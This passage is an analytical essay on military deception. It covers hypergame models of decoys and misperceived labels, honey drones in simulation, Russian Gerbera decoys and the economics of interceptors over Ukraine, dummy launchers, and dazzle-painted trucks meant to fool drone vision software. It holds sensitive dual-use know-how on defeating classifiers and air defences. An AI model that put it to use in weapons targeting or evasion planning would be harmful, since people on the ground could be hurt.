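A stealthy convoy at the Crossroads cannot turn back to the Fork, even though an unsuspecting observer would then send it on to the Depot. The observer thinks the convoy wants to reach the Dummy, which is one road away, so turning around would give the observer a reason to check its labels. The convoy has to drive on to the Dummy, where it gains nothing.

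Deleting every move that is irrational in the observer's game and working backwards from the Depot again gives the deceiver's region. The only remaining road from the Fork leads to the Depot, so the Fork joins the region. The Bridge doesn't join, because both of its roads look safe to the observer, and the observer might send the convoy back to the Camp every time. The mistake therefore adds one place to the convoy's region, as in the original example.

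The result improves if the observer chooses at random between moves that look equally good. The convoy can then keep returning to the Bridge until it gets through. If each attempt has an even chance of success, the chance that the convoy has not got through after ten attempts is below 0.1%.

| Situation | Places from which the convoy wins |
|---|---|
| The observer has the true labels | Depot |
| The observer's mistaken view of the game | Dummy, Crossroads |
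| Stealthy deception, against any rational observer | Depot, Fork |
| Stealthy deception, if the observer chooses at random | Depot, Fork, Bridge, Camp |

Kulkarni and colleagues call a win within a fixed number of steps "sure" and a win with probability one "almost-sure". In games of this kind with correct labels, the sure and almost-sure winning regions are always the same. A wrong label can make them differ, because the observer cannot tell which of its apparently equal moves is safe.

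Real goals often have several steps. Kulkarni and Fu (2020), in *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense*, write such goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. In the formula ◇(user(1) ∧ ◇root(2)), the diamond means "eventually". The formula is true if an intruder gets a user's access to computer 1 and then full control of computer 2. The algorithm tracks the current place, how much of the goal a player has actually achieved, and how much the observer believes that player has achieved. Tracking all three enlarges the map, and the time needed to compute a sure win grows only in proportion to the enlarged map's size.

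Hiding a capability gives the deceiver a weaker guarantee than planting a false label. Kulkarni and Fu (2021), in *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception*, study an observer that labels every place correctly but doesn't know all the deceiver's moves. It learns of a hidden move when it sees the deceiver use it. They prove that this ignorance never enlarges the region of sure wins, though it can enlarge the region of almost-sure ones. An observer that underestimates the deceiver thinks too many of its own moves are safe, but the safe moves are still among them, and it might pick those every time by luck. A false label can make the observer reject its only safe move, as it did at the Fork. In their four-place example, the deceiver also has to save its hidden move until that move wins immediately, because an observer that has already seen it can block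 the deceiver for ever.

### Where to put the decoys

*Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) reverses the roles, making the observer an attacker who tries to reach a real target and the deceiver a defender with a limited number of decoys. The attacker doesn't know that decoys exist. Some decoys are traps that look like ordinary places, and others are fake targets that look worth attacking. On a computer network, a trap can be a flaw that the defender has repaired but that still looks open, and a fake target can be a copy of a data server. Reaching either kind of decoy ends the attack in this model. This is realistic for a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it hits a dummy.

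Whether a fake target is better than a trap depends on how the attacker chooses its route. Suppose an attacker is two steps from a real radar and one step from a fake one. A greedy attacker makes only moves that reduce the number of steps it needs to be certain of reaching a target, so it goes to the fake radar. If the defender had put a trap there instead, the attacker would have seen no target there and gone to the real radar. Kulkarni and colleagues prove that, against greedy attackers, fake targets protect at least as many positions as traps in the same places.

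Fake targets lose their advantage over traps if the attacker chooses at random among all the moves that leave it able to reach a target eventually. It may then take the road to the real radar even though the fake one is nearer. Against such an attacker, traps and fake targets in the same places protect the same positions, and never more than they would against a greedy attacker. Randomness helped the convoy at the Bridge, where the alternative was an observer that might choose the right road every time. But a greedy attacker is easier to mislead than a random one because it considers fewer routes.

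The defender wants to place its decoys so that they protect as many positions as possible. The paper measures success as the value of deception:

VoD = (positions from which the decoys let the defender win) / (positions from which the attacker would otherwise win)

The second number leaves out positions in which the attacker has already reached its target. Comparing all layouts quickly becomes impractical as decoys are added. With 43 candidate places, there are 903 ways to place two identical decoys and 962,598 ways to place five. The paper's algorithm instead places one decoy at a time, each where it adds most to the protected region, and places all the fake targets before the traps. It solves only 205 games to place five decoys.

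This shortcut is guaranteed to protect at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many positions as the best layout if decoys together protect only the positions that each would protect alone. Decoys protect more together at a junction with two equally short roads to a target, where one trap can't guarantee to catch the attacker but a trap on each road can. An algorithm that adds one decoy at a time may miss such a pair.

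Kulkarni and colleagues also claim the guarantee for a second case, in which the regions that any two new decoys protect overlap only where existing decoys already give protection. Read literally, this condition is almost useless because it holds only if each decoy protects just its own position. If a decoy catches attackers who start somewhere else, its region overlaps with that of a decoy at their starting point.

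In one test, a cat guards two pieces of cheese from a mouse on a seven-by-seven grid. The game has 4,050 states, each a combination of their positions and whose turn it is. The best single trap, beside one of the cheeses, gives a value of deception of 0.28, and a second trap raises it to 0.5. Traps work best close to the real cheese because more of the mouse's routes pass through those cells. The algorithm put the first fake cheese in the middle of the grid, where it diverts the mouse before the mouse gets near the real cheese.

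Other tests used random maps with 150 states and five decoys. On one map, the algorithm put its first two fake targets where they gave a value of 0.79, although another pair of places would have given 0.81. It had started with the best single place, which wasn't in the better pair. The loss was small, but Kulkarni and colleagues show only four maps, which they picked because the results were interesting, so the tests don't show how large the loss usually is.

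### Vane's table and the fear of being outguessed

The graph models treat the observer's labels as known. A deceiver often has several theories about what the enemy believes and some doubt about all of them. Russell Vane's hypergame normal form is designed for this situation. It combines an ordinary payoff table with a list of ways in which the opponent might be playing, and gives each a probability. Trencsenyi and colleagues illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors:

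| What the opponent may be doing | Probability | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing without Scissors | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Playing as people do in data from online games | 0.25 | 0.326 | 0.346 | 0.328 |
| Playing the equilibrium mix | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Weighted average | | 0.415 | 0.420 | 0.165 |

A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Paper beats Rock and loses to Scissors, so its expected value against the average opponent is 0.415 − 0.165, or about 0.25. Rock's is about −0.25, and Scissors' is almost zero. A player who trusts these beliefs should play Paper.

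Vane's hypergame expected utility, under which the Ardennes plan was worth 5 − 3g, allows for the chance that these beliefs are wrong. It weights the expected payoff by 1 − g and the worst case by g, the fear of being outguessed. The worst case for Paper is −1, so its value is 0.25 − 1.25g. The equilibrium mix is worth zero whatever the opponent does, so Paper is better only while g is below about 0.20. A cautious player might combine the two, but this doesn't change the threshold. For example, playing Paper 40% of the time and the equilibrium mix otherwise reduces the possible gain and loss in the same proportion.

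The beliefs matter at least as much as g. The table assumes that an opponent who doesn't know about Scissors plays Rock half the time, although a rational one would always play Paper. If the first row is changed to all Paper, Scissors becomes the best choice, with a value of about 0.50, and beats the equilibrium mix until g reaches about 0.34. Paper is then worth nothing. A deceiver who correctly identifies what the enemy doesn't know can still choose the wrong move by misjudging what the enemy will do as a result.

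Few researchers have adopted this form. Of the 49 papers that Trencsenyi and colleagues examined, 11 use it, 36 use hypergames with levels, and two combine both.

Much of the work that uses Vane's formula is about computer networks, and analysts usually fixed g in advance. Wan, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Foureye*, instead estimate it during play from how long each side has watched the other. In their model, an intruder goes through six stages, from reconnaissance to data theft. At each step, the intruder looks for a neighbouring machine that is easy to break into. The defender's fake machines contain nothing important but have more serious software flaws than the real servers, with severity scores of 7 to 10 on a ten-point scale, compared with 3 to 7. These flaws attract the intruder, although a suspicious one might take an unusually easy machine as a warning.

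### Drones that attract the attack

*Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a fleet of surveillance drones. The fleet has to scan an area 750 metres square, divided into 25 cells. An attacker on the ground tries to stop it with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a drone with messages until it can't communicate or crashes. Fifteen drones carry out the mission, and five honey drones without cameras are there to attract the attacks.

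The attacker can't tell honey drones from mission drones, so it chooses targets by the strength of their radio signals. A drone with a strong signal can normally be overwhelmed with less power. The honey drones therefore transmit more strongly than the mission drones, by 5 decibels in the default settings. Distance can offset this difference. In the study's formula for signal loss, 5 decibels is equivalent to a factor of about 1.33 in distance, so the signal from a mission drone 300 metres from the attacker appears as strong as that from a honey drone at 400 metres. The defender must also keep the honey drones close enough to be useful, and the algorithm that positions them assigns each one two to four mission drones to protect.

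A honey drone absorbs attacks and also gives the deceiver feedback about them. It runs a deliberately vulnerable system inside a separate, monitored one. When the monitor detects an attack, it reports which communication port the attacker used, and the lead drone changes that port on the mission drones. A plywood launcher provides feedback only if somebody watches it.

In each round, the defender chooses one of ten signal levels, and the attacker, which can attack up to five drones at once, chooses which of ten ranges of signal strength to target. The defender uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions and gradually favours those that complete more of the mission. Such a network normally starts by choosing at random, which is dangerous for a fleet already under attack. Wan and colleagues therefore use Vane's formula to calculate which levels look best, and weight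 the network's initial choices towards them. The network can move away from these levels as it learns.

They compared this method with four alternatives and ran each scenario 100 times in simulation:

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The fleet has no protection | Highest reward for the attacker in most scenarios |
| Intrusion detection | Software looks for signs of an attack | Completed less of the mission than the honey drones |
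| ContainerDrone | Limits the computing power an attack can use up, and stops services at the limit | Drones survived but hovered without working, and used the most energy |
| Honey drones with a fixed signal | Decoys, but no learning | Completed more than the defences without decoys |
| Honey drones with hypergame-guided learning | Decoys that adjust their signal | Completed the most |

The guided honey drones completed up to twice as much of the mission as the defences without decoys. Against an attacker that never changed its strategy, they completed more than 95%. They did less well against attackers that adapted, and an attacker using the hypergame calculation did the most damage. Letting the attacker attack more than five drones at once made little further difference, probably because it could not find enough drones with a suitable signal.

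The figure of "up to twice" is a best case, and it combines the effects of the decoys and the learning. Honey drones with a fixed signal already beat the other defences, so the decoys account for much of the gain. The comparison among honey drones shows more clearly what hypergame theory contributes. After about 60 rounds of training, guided learning performed best, followed by ordinary learning, the hypergame calculation alone and the fixed signal. Nobody has tested the system on physical drones. The simulated mission never changed, and the method loses some of its advantage when the defender has no earlier data about attacks.

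The study also changes Vane's formula in ways that matter for deception. The defender's g depends on N, the number of attacks that the honey drones have reported:

g = e^(−λN)

The constant λ sets how quickly confidence grows. If λ is 0.2, for example, g starts at 1 and falls below 0.20 after nine reports. The value of g can't rise again during the mission, even if the attacker changes its behaviour and makes the earlier reports useless. An attacker could exploit this by holding back a new method until late in the mission, when the defender has watched the old behaviour for longest and is most confident.

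The other change is to the weight of the worst case. Vane's version counts it in full, however unlikely the player thinks it is. Wan and colleagues multiply it by the number of enemy strategies and by the player's estimate of its probability. With ten strategies, a worst case that the player gives a 1% chance has a tenth of its full weight, and one that the player considers impossible has none. This weakens the protection where a deceived player most needs it. A French staff using this version in 1940 could have greatly feared being outguessed and still given no weight to an attack through the Ardennes.

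### Perfect reasoning from wrong labels

The observer in the graph models has some wrong labels but draws perfect conclusions from them. This description fits some machines better than it fits a human staff, which can be wrong about the facts and also reason badly. Suppose a drone accepts its classifier's highest-scoring label as fact and then uses route-planning software to find the best path to a target. The planner may be close to perfect even when the labels are wrong, so if the classifier mistakes a decoy for a target, every later decision will be based on that mistake.

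Such a drone differs from the models' observer because most route planners don't check whether the other side's movements make sense. If the observer at the Fork were software of this kind, the convoy could turn around at the Crossroads without arousing suspicion, and the Crossroads would become part of the convoy's winning region. Stealth matters again if an operator is watching, because a person may wonder why a convoy has driven away from its own depot.

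Classifier errors are also matters of degree. In the graph models, a dummy either passes as a depot or doesn't, and the deceiver knows which. Suppose instead that the classifier takes the dummy for a depot 80% of the time and misses the camouflaged depot 80% of the time, independently. At the Fork, four things can happen:

| Dummy | Camouflage | Probability | What the observer does at the Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
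| Works | Works | 64% | Sends the convoy to the Depot |
| Works | Fails | 16% | Sees two depots, thinks it has lost and may choose either road |
| Fails | Works | 16% | Sees no depot and may choose either road |
| Fails | Fails | 4% | Sends the convoy to the Crossroads |

If the observer tosses a coin whenever it sees no difference between the roads, the convoy reaches the depot on its first visit to the Fork 80% of the time, so a win that was certain is now only likely. The deceiver also can't tell which row of the table applies, so it doesn't know which of its moves would look suspicious.

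Whether the errors are independent matters even more when an army uses several decoys. Copies of one dummy tend to succeed or fail together because the same network responds to the same features in each. Suppose two decoys each fool a classifier 80% of the time. If the classifier's errors are independent, at least one decoy works 96% of the time and both work 64% of the time. If the decoys always succeed or fail together, both figures are 80%. A defender who needs only one decoy to work should therefore use different designs, while one who has to cover both roads at a junction may do better with two copies of the same design. The placement algorithm assumes that every decoy works, so it doesn't account for this difference.

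A classifier's labels can also change during the game. A score near the threshold may cross it from one image to the next, and a dummy that looks convincing from a kilometre away may not from a hundred metres. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that if observers discover the truth when they reach a decoy, the deceiver's goal should include keeping them away from it. That suits a dummy depot meant to make the enemy block the wrong road, but not a fake target, which works only if the attacker reaches it.

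In the 2024 study, Kulkarni and colleagues leave out what an attacker does after discovering the deception, because its behaviour could become too complex to model. This limit suits an attack that ends when a single drone is lost to a decoy, but not a campaign of hundreds of drones over several months, in which the attacker's staff can compare the strikes with what they later learn about the targets. They can then correct a label, retrain the classifier or tell the planner that some targets are probably false. Any of these changes gives the attacker a new L₂, and the defender has to work out its decoy layout again without knowing exactly what the new labels are.

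## Decoy drones over Ukraine since 2024

Unlike the attacker in Kulkarni and colleagues' placement model, who doesn't know that decoys exist, Ukraine's air defence crews have known about them for two years. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in November 2024 that Russia was using cheap imitation drones to overload air defences (Hodunova, 2024, *Russia trying to overload Ukraine's air defense with decoy drones*). The crews still have to shoot at decoys despite knowing this, and a simple signalling game shows why.

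The decoys imitate the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia builds under the name Geran. The Shahed flies hundreds of kilometres to fixed coordinates and explodes. The Gerbera is a smaller decoy with the same triangular wing, made of foam and plywood. The Parodiya is a simpler wooden drone. The Associated Press's *Operation False Target* traced armed drones and unarmed decoys to the same factory, in the Alabuga economic zone east of Moscow.

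A small foam aircraft returns a weak radar echo, which would give it away. CAPSS (2025), an Indian institute for air-power studies, describes the remedy on some Gerberas as a 3D-printed Luneburg lens wrapped in foil. Such a lens is a ball whose material slows radio waves most at the centre and hardly at all at the surface. Waves arriving from one direction therefore meet at a point on the far side, where the foil reflects them, and they leave the ball in the direction they came from. Engineers express the strength of an echo as an area, the radar cross section. For an ideal lens of radius R and a radar of wavelength λ, it is:

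σ = 4π³R⁴ / λ²

For a lens with a radius of 5 centimetres and a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres, this gives 0.86 square metres, about 110 times the lens's frontal area. On a radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, the same lens returns an echo an eleventh as strong. A lens that makes a Gerbera look like a Shahed on one radar may therefore fail on another, and crews with both radars could in principle compare the echoes.

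### How many decoys, and at what price

Decoys made up more than half of the drones Russia sent in late 2024, according to the Associated Press. In October 2025, Ukrainian Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat put the share at 40% (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, reports 2,066 decoys among 5,131 drones in December, also about 40%. KAS (2026), a German political foundation, put the share at about 37% in February 2026 and 35% in April.

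By November 2026 the share of decoys had probably fallen much further. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a newsletter that compiles official figures, counted 6,421 drones launched at Ukraine that month. About 44% were jet-powered Gerans. The number of decoys was unknown, but Owl Insight judged it "highly likely a low number". Russia was still using them, and NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026) reported that the Air Force listed both types of decoy in an attack on the night before 1 November.

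A Gerbera costs about $10,000, which is more likely to be a fifth to a half of the price of a Shahed than the tenth that CAPSS gives. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts a Shahed at $35,000, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2026) gives a range of $20,000 to $50,000. Interceptor prices vary far more. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives $2,500 for the Sting, a Ukrainian drone that hunts other drones, and several hundred thousand to several million dollars for a Western surface-to-air missile. Édouard Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and founded Fog Defence, which makes decoys.

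### Why crews fire at everything

Let r be the share of incoming drones that are armed, D the average damage an armed drone would do if nobody fired at it, and c the cost of a shot. If every shot hits, firing at an unidentified drone saves rD on average, so the crew should fire when:

rD > c

Suppose D, the expected damage from an armed drone if no one defends against it, is $200,000, and an interceptor costs $2,500. Firing is then worthwhile if more than 1.25% of the drones are armed, or more than 2.5% if only half the shots hit. CSIS found that Shaheds hit their targets less than 10% of the time, but this is partly because Ukraine shoots at them. A crew that estimated D from past damage per drone would therefore set it too low.

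If the lens works, the outcome is pooling, and the crew's estimate of the probability that a drone is armed stays at r after the radar detects it. With r at 60%, as in Ihnat's figures, it is worth spending up to $120,000 a shot. To lower r to 1.25%, Russia would need 79 decoys for every armed drone, which would cost $790,000. Russia therefore can't use these decoys to stop a crew with cheap interceptors from firing, though it can make the crew waste some.

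Neither side gains by departing from this arrangement on its own. If Russia left out the lens, crews could recognise a Gerbera and ignore it. If crews ignored everything that looked like a Gerbera, Russia could put explosives in Gerberas. LB.ua (2026) reports that a Gerbera can carry a warhead of up to 2.5 kilograms, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new decoy drone is all Chinese parts* describes another decoy that can carry 15 kilograms.

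CSIS gives the Shahed's warhead as 40 kilograms. On the crude assumption that damage is proportional to warhead weight, a decoy with a 15-kilogram warhead would do $75,000 of damage in this example, and a $2,500 shot would be justified if at least one such decoy in 30 were armed. For the 2.5-kilogram warhead, at least one in five would have to be armed. Even a crew that could identify every Gerbera perfectly would need to know how often Russia arms them to decide whether to fire.

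The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance argues that a defender can shoot down most of the drones and still lose the exchange if stopping each one costs ten to a hundred times its price. That ratio matters over months, when each side has to keep buying drones or interceptors, but it is a poor guide to whether to fire at a single drone. If a drone that may be a $10,000 decoy is heading for a substation whose loss would cost $5 million, a $1 million missile is worth firing when the chance that the drone is armed exceeds 20%, whatever the drone cost.

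Maurin proposes a similar test for the deceiver, which a decoy passes if the enemy spends more on engaging it than the deceiver spent on making it. A Gerbera passes easily if it draws a missile, but if it draws Sting interceptors, it passes only by using up more than four. Cheap interceptors therefore made the decoys cost the deceiver more than they cost the enemy, even though no one had learned to recognise them.

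### When a classifier starts to matter

The analyst Samuel Bendett told CEPA, another Washington think tank, that it is extremely difficult to tell real drones from fake ones during an attack. He thought AI could eventually do it from a drone's size, motor sound and flight pattern, none of which the lens alters.

Suppose such a classifier exists and is right 90% of the time on both armed drones and decoys, and half the drones are armed. Out of 100 drones, it labels 50 as decoys, but 5 of those are armed. Letting a drone labeled a decoy pass therefore risks $20,000 on average, eight times the price of the interceptor, so the crew should still fire at every drone, even though the classifier has given it much better information.

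It starts to matter when a shot costs more than $20,000. Above that price the crew should fire only at drones labelled armed, nine in ten of which really are, so that a shot saves $180,000 on average. The classifier's value is the difference between the best result with it and the best result without it:

| Cost of a shot | Best policy without the classifier | Best policy with it | Value per incoming drone |
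|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 | Fire at all | Fire at all | $0 |
| $20,000 | Fire at all | Firing at "decoys" makes no difference | $0 |
| $50,000 | Fire at all | Fire at "armed" only | $15,000 |
| $100,000 | Firing makes no difference | Fire at "armed" only | $40,000 |
| $150,000 | Hold fire | Fire at "armed" only | $15,000 |
| Above $180,000 | Hold fire | Hold fire | $0 |

The classifier is most valuable when the crew would otherwise be undecided. A crew with $2,500 interceptors would let a drone pass only if the software were right more than 98.75% of the time. The only error that matters here is labelling an armed drone as a decoy, so a developer could help the crew more by reducing that error than by raising overall accuracy.

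### Running out of interceptors

All this assumes that the crew can buy another interceptor for every drone. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* reports that Kyiv is often forced to prioritise. Firing an interceptor then means giving up what it could have saved elsewhere, which may be worth far more than the interceptor's price.

Take 50 armed drones and 50 decoys again, with interceptors that always hit:

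| Interceptors available | Armed drones that get through without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 32 |
| 40 | 30 | 14 |
| 60 | 20 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

When the supply is limited to 40 interceptors, still at $2,500 each, the previously worthless classifier prevents 16 hits, or $3.2 million of damage. A crew that fired one at a drone labelled as a decoy would prevent $20,000 of damage on average, but give up the $180,000 the interceptor could have saved elsewhere.

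A shortage of interceptors changes the deceiver's calculation just as much. Against 100 interceptors, the 50 decoys cost Russia $500,000 and Ukraine $125,000. If Ukraine has only 40 interceptors and no classifier, the decoys let 20 more armed drones through, 30 of the 50 instead of 10. For the same $500,000, Russia could buy 14 more Shaheds at $35,000 each, and 14 more would get through. Decoys are the better purchase at that price, but not if a Shahed costs less than $25,000, which is within the Alliance's range. They are also the worse purchase if Ukraine has the classifier, even though it is wrong one time in ten, because they then let only 4 more armed drones through.

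Interception teams are short of people as well as interceptors. *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a race to find crews. Jamming eases both shortages because it can throw many drones off course without anyone choosing among them. A Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that jamming neutralised nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks, according to CSIS (2026). If jamming stopped half of each kind of drone in the example, 40 interceptors without a classifier would let 5 armed drones through instead of 30. Russia has responded with antennas that resist jamming. CSIS found that Russia changes its drones within weeks of seeing how they perform, so a classifier trained on earlier drones may also need frequent retraining.

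Russia also makes some armed drones look more dangerous than they are. Kyiv Post quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that mock-ups of the R-60 air-to-air missile are fitted to Shaheds to intimidate Ukrainian pilots and draw the attention of interceptor units. A Shahed is worth shooting down with or without a missile, so a mock-up gains Russia little unless interceptors are scarce. In that case, it can raise one Shahed's priority as a target and let another through.

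The jet-powered Gerans may explain why decoys have become rarer. Cheap interceptor drones are unlikely to catch them, according to RUSI, so crews need more expensive or scarcer weapons. That should make a decoy jet very useful. But a foam drone with a propeller can cheaply fake a jet's size on radar, not its speed, and a decoy that flew fast enough would need a jet engine, which would remove much of the saving. Nobody has shown that Russia reasoned this way. In Ukrinform's *Росія запускає до 200 ударних дронів щоночі та понад 100 вдень* (2026), Ihnat explains the daily mix of jets and ordinary Shaheds by the target, the weather and how quickly Russia wants to hit.

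Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet-powered Shahed drones and neutralised 91% of its other drones between 22 and 28 November 2026, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. About 255 jet-powered drones and roughly 70 others escaped. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, reported that the commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put the shoot-down rate for jet-powered drones at 80% on 6 December.

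The figure for the slower drones is hard to interpret because it pools decoys with armed drones. If 40% of them were decoys, as a year earlier, the share of armed drones that got through could be anywhere from zero to 15%, depending on how many of the 9% that escaped were armed. An air force has to count the two kinds separately to know how well it is doing, but the decoys make that difficult.

### A launcher in plain view

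Russian troops also use decoys on the ground. On 2 December 2026 Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* described a dummy launcher that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had discovered. The Russians leave such dummies in plain view near well-hidden working equipment. When a real weapon fires, Ukrainian drone operators search the area for it and may find the dummy first. In this case the observers were people watching video from reconnaissance drones.

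The operators know that something in the area has just fired, so they have good reason to expect a launcher there. The dummy only has to look like the launcher they are searching for. This is misleading deception, and it works best on an observer who stops searching after the first find.

The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, described a second case, in which the Russians camouflaged a damaged tank to resemble one that had fired. The working tank stood nearby in a better hiding place. A classifier that labelled the wreck "tank" would have been correct, as would a second sensor that gave the same label, but the operators needed to search elsewhere to find the working tank. Like the uncovered battery in Hespanha's game, the wreck was a real object that drew attention away from a more important one.

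A dummy has to stand near the real weapon to be a believable source of its fire, but operators who recognise the dummy then know where to search for the weapon. If the Russians always put dummies near working launchers, a recognised dummy becomes a good indicator of a launcher, so they would do better to place some where there is no launcher. These reports come from cases in which the Ukrainians recognised the dummy. A brigade can't publish footage of a dummy that it still believes was a launcher, so the reports don't show how often dummies succeed.

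There is even less evidence of a machine being deceived. In *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, Miller (2026) reported in November on Russian mannequins. According to the article's summary, "Russian AI systems" could mistake a mannequin for a soldier, but this confuses the two sides, since the mannequins were Russian and the drones Ukrainian. The summary also describes only a possible error, not one that any software made.

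### Deceiving the whole chain

Maurin argues that military deception should now be aimed at the entire automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as at the enemy commander. The article discloses that Maurin's company sells the kind of product this would require. Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result" and adds that not every targeting chain is automated.

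Maurin did observe a human reaction. In January 2025 the Ukrainians at Pokrovsk did not know whether they still held a trench that their men were to occupy the next day. Assuming the Russians were listening, Maurin made a radio call in which he pretended to be in the trench and asked for help. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check, which revealed who held the trench. Paul Moose called this probing the channel. One probe was enough because the reaction was immediate and a drone filmed it.

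A classifier alone would not have produced a visible reaction like someone walking out of the bunker. A deceiver can learn from the classifier's reaction only if a later stage of the chain does something visible, such as sending a drone.

The whole chain matters whether its stages are people or software. Suppose a decoy passes the radar 90% of the time, the interceptor's camera half the time and the operator's final check half the time. It then draws a completed attack in 22.5% of cases. But in the 90% of cases where it passes the radar, a crew may launch an interceptor that is then no longer free to chase another drone. A designer would therefore underrate the decoy by testing it only against the last stage, and overrate it by testing it only against the radar.

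Maurin hypothesises that a new imitation will work best when the enemy first meets it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it, and that even a rejected decoy will take up an analyst's attention or a classifier's capacity. The second effect is more plausible for analysts than for software, which can usually sort images much faster than a person, although a small computer on board a drone might struggle. The first effect is likely, but the labels matter only if they change what the crew does. A crew with plenty of $2,500 interceptors would keep shooting at a decoy even if its software had learned to recognise it nine times out of ten.

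## Trucks painted to confuse drone vision in 2026

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of army trucks covered in black and white stripes. According to the bloggers, the stripes were meant to confuse software. They make a truck easier to see for a person watching a drone's video, whereas a dummy launcher has to look real to that person.

Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply traffic up to 200 kilometres behind the front. One of its weapons was the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone that cost $6,000, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. An operator selected an object, which the software might have flagged, and the drone flew into it by itself, so one person could supervise several Hornets. The roads they searched also carried civilian vehicles.

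Defense Express reported a striped KamAZ truck on 30 May, according to UNITED24 Media, a state-backed Ukrainian outlet. Two days later, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) described two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls, both covering most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. RFE/RL took the swirls as a sign that the patterns might already be evolving. But both patterns had appeared within days of the first reports, so the swirls may be another unit's design.

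The name "dazzle camouflage" comes from a scheme that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. His patterns made it hard for an officer at a periscope to judge a ship's course and speed, and so to aim a torpedo. Such an estimate matters less for a drone that can steer until impact, so the paint on the trucks has to work earlier, while software is still searching the image for a truck. In a closer precedent, Russia laid old tyres on the wings of its bombers in 2023. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

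### Strange to software, obvious to people

Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that engineers give such software a very large number of labelled images, from which it learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with the labels. If most of the Russian trucks in those images are forest green and many carry the letter Z, green paint and a Z will raise a vehicle's score as a truck, although neither makes it one. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that dazzle paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution".

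Drone software has to find objects as well as name them. A simple classifier would give even a strange-looking truck some label, but a detector can give the part of the image containing the truck a low score for every object type and report nothing.

Engineers could make the software accept more variation in how a truck looks, but De Cubber warned that software trained on military buses might then give school buses the same label. Applying labels narrowly protects bystanders on a road with civilian traffic, but it also makes it easier for a truck to avoid recognition by changing its paint.

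People rely much less on the paint to recognize a truck. Anyone who sees a cab, a cargo bed and six wheels on a road knows they are looking at one. Black and white stripes also stand out against fields far more than green does. Newdick concludes that the patterns are useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see the truck, even through a camera.

Newdick also suggests that engineers could train drones to hunt for the patterns, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology, was more cautious in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 article republished by Modern Ghana. She warned that software trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Her warning matters more in this campaign because the drones search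 roads that civilians use. Russia could also exploit such training by painting stripes on wrecks.

### Did the paint work?

The published reports contain opinions about the paint but no results. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said on 3 June that the paint would not prevent strikes "in any way", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and had good reason to say this whether or not it was true. He was also referring to hitting painted vehicles, but the paint is more likely to affect whether a drone finds them.

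One of the Russian bloggers doubted that breaking up a truck's outline would affect modern software, and added that only combat would show whether it did. By contrast, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), from Humphreys's own Radionavigation Lab, states that experts "confirm" that the stripes can confuse optical systems. The experts had given a reason to expect this but no test results. The laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), published in July, also explains why the stripes might work but gives no count of trucks hit or missed.

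Footage would not settle the question, for much the same reason as with the dummy launchers. A truck that the software missed leaves no video. Russia has better data, because it knows how many trucks of each kind set out and how many came back. But suppose it loses 5% of plain trucks per trip and the stripes cut this to 3%. By the usual statistical standards, Russia would need about 1,500 trips of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the Ukrainians might have retrained their software by then.

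### Tests on full-size cars

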